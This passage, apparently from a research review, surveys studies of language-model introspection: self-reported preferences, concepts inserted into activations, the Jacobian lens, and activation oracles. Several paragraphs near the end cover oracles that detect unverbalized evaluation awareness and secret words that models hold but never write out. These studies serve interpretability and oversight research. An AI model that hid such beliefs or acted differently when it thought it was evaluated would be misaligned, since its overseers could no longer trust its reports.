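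The researchers first checked that the training had worked. They estimated how much importance the models gave each attribute from the models' choices, and these estimates correlated with the intended values at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' own reports correlated with the estimates at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Training the models on examples of accurate reports made their reports more accurate.

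These correlations are well above zero but far from perfect. People's reports in Morris and colleagues' studies had average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, although the tasks were different. The researchers argue that the models were doing more than making an informed guess, but they take no position on whether the models were introspecting, or drawing on their own internal states. A model might instead generate a few hypothetical choices, predict what it would choose, and infer its preferences from those predictions. That could produce an accurate report without direct access to how it decides.

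### Concepts inserted into the activations

Other experiments insert a concept into a model's activations and test whether the model can detect it. Researchers can find the pattern for a concept by recording the activations on a prompt about it and subtracting the average for prompts about other things. They then add the pattern to the model's activations while it processes a question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told the model in the prompt that they might have inserted a "thought" and asked it to report any it detected.

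When the researchers inserted nothing, none of the production models they tested claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. Frequent false alarms are therefore unlikely, although a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with this result. When Claude Opus 4.1 detected a concept, it said so before the insertion had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. The researchers caution that it may have made up other details, such as emotional reactions to the insertion.

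A model might pass this test only because the inserted concept makes the prompt look unusual, which would let the model report that something is wrong without having access to what the concept is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald, who investigated this possibility. They found that models could often detect a change but made up the concept, which suggests that detecting a concept and identifying it are separate abilities.

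*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a design that addresses several alternative explanations. The researchers insert a concept into the model during the first part of a conversation and remove it before asking about it. They fix the text of that first part, so it contains no clue. The model has to identify the concept by its number in a newly shuffled list, so merely being more likely to write related words would not help. Inserting a concept had an average effect of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same strength.

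The researchers offer a modest interpretation, that the inserted pattern persists inside the model and later processing uses it to answer the question. They suggest "concept-specific intervention reporting" as another name for the ability, and cite evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish changes to their activations from comparable changes to their input.

Training can make the ability much stronger. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect insertions with up to 95.5% accuracy. The models identified 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training and gave no false alarms. However, noticing an inserted concept is much simpler than explaining an answer. A model that correctly reports that "lightning" is in its activations could still be wrong about whether the concept influenced a decision.

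### Which internal states a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined which of a model's internal states it can report. The researchers developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an internal state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer of the model, they calculate

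J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the model's internal state at that layer when it processes the token at position t, and h_final(t′) is its state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first state would change the second. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, to find what a state generally makes the model likely to say rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying a new state by J and converting the result into scores for words gives a ranked list.

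In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. When they replaced the lens's pattern for soccer with its pattern for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". They also told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although neither number was in the sentence.

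The researchers tested whether these patterns matter more for reports than other activations do. They split the full pattern for each concept into two parts. One part consisted of up to 16 of the lens's patterns and typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the other part was the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to replace the concept Claude had chosen.

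| What the researchers swapped | New concept reached Claude's five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own pattern for the word | 88% |
| The lens part of the full concept | 59% |
| The rest of the full concept | 5% |

The effect of the rest of the concept fell to zero when the researchers also stopped it from recreating the lens patterns at later layers. The lens part was bound to have some advantage, because the researchers had defined the lens by its effect on words. But the other 93% contributed surprisingly little, even at the same strength.

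They also found that Claude used some information without making it available in this form. When they asked it to predict the next word of a passage about past events, it continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as Claude read the same passage. So a question can change which information Claude can report. Claude may not have described its two paths for addition partly because the relevant information never reached a form it could put into words, but the experiment did not test that.

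The lens's lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version only finds concepts that correspond to a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the second limit with methods that produce longer phrases. It tests them on fill-in-the-blank questions that require an unstated concept, as the question about Dallas required Texas, so the researchers know what a good description should include.

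### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Unlike the Jacobian lens, it can answer in sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, insert activations from the other model at those positions, and add a question in English. The oracle is usually a copy of the model it examines, with some extra training.

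Researchers can use an oracle to look for information that a model leaves out of its own explanations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in ordinary use. It takes activations from three depths in the network. It also asks the question with the options in both orders, because an oracle might favour whichever option came last.

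An oracle's answer is still an explanation written by a language model, so it may also be plausible but unfaithful. If the activations contain most of the prompt's content, an oracle could infer what a typical model would believe in that situation without finding the belief itself. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not show that it was absent.

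One way to check an oracle is to ask it a question with a known answer. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used models that had learned a secret word in training but did not write it in their outputs, and asked four oracles to recover the word from the models' activations. The study compared ways of estimating how confident a user should be in an oracle's answer. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number did not help for any of the four. When the user could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. For open-ended answers, the most reliable method was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the answers agreed.
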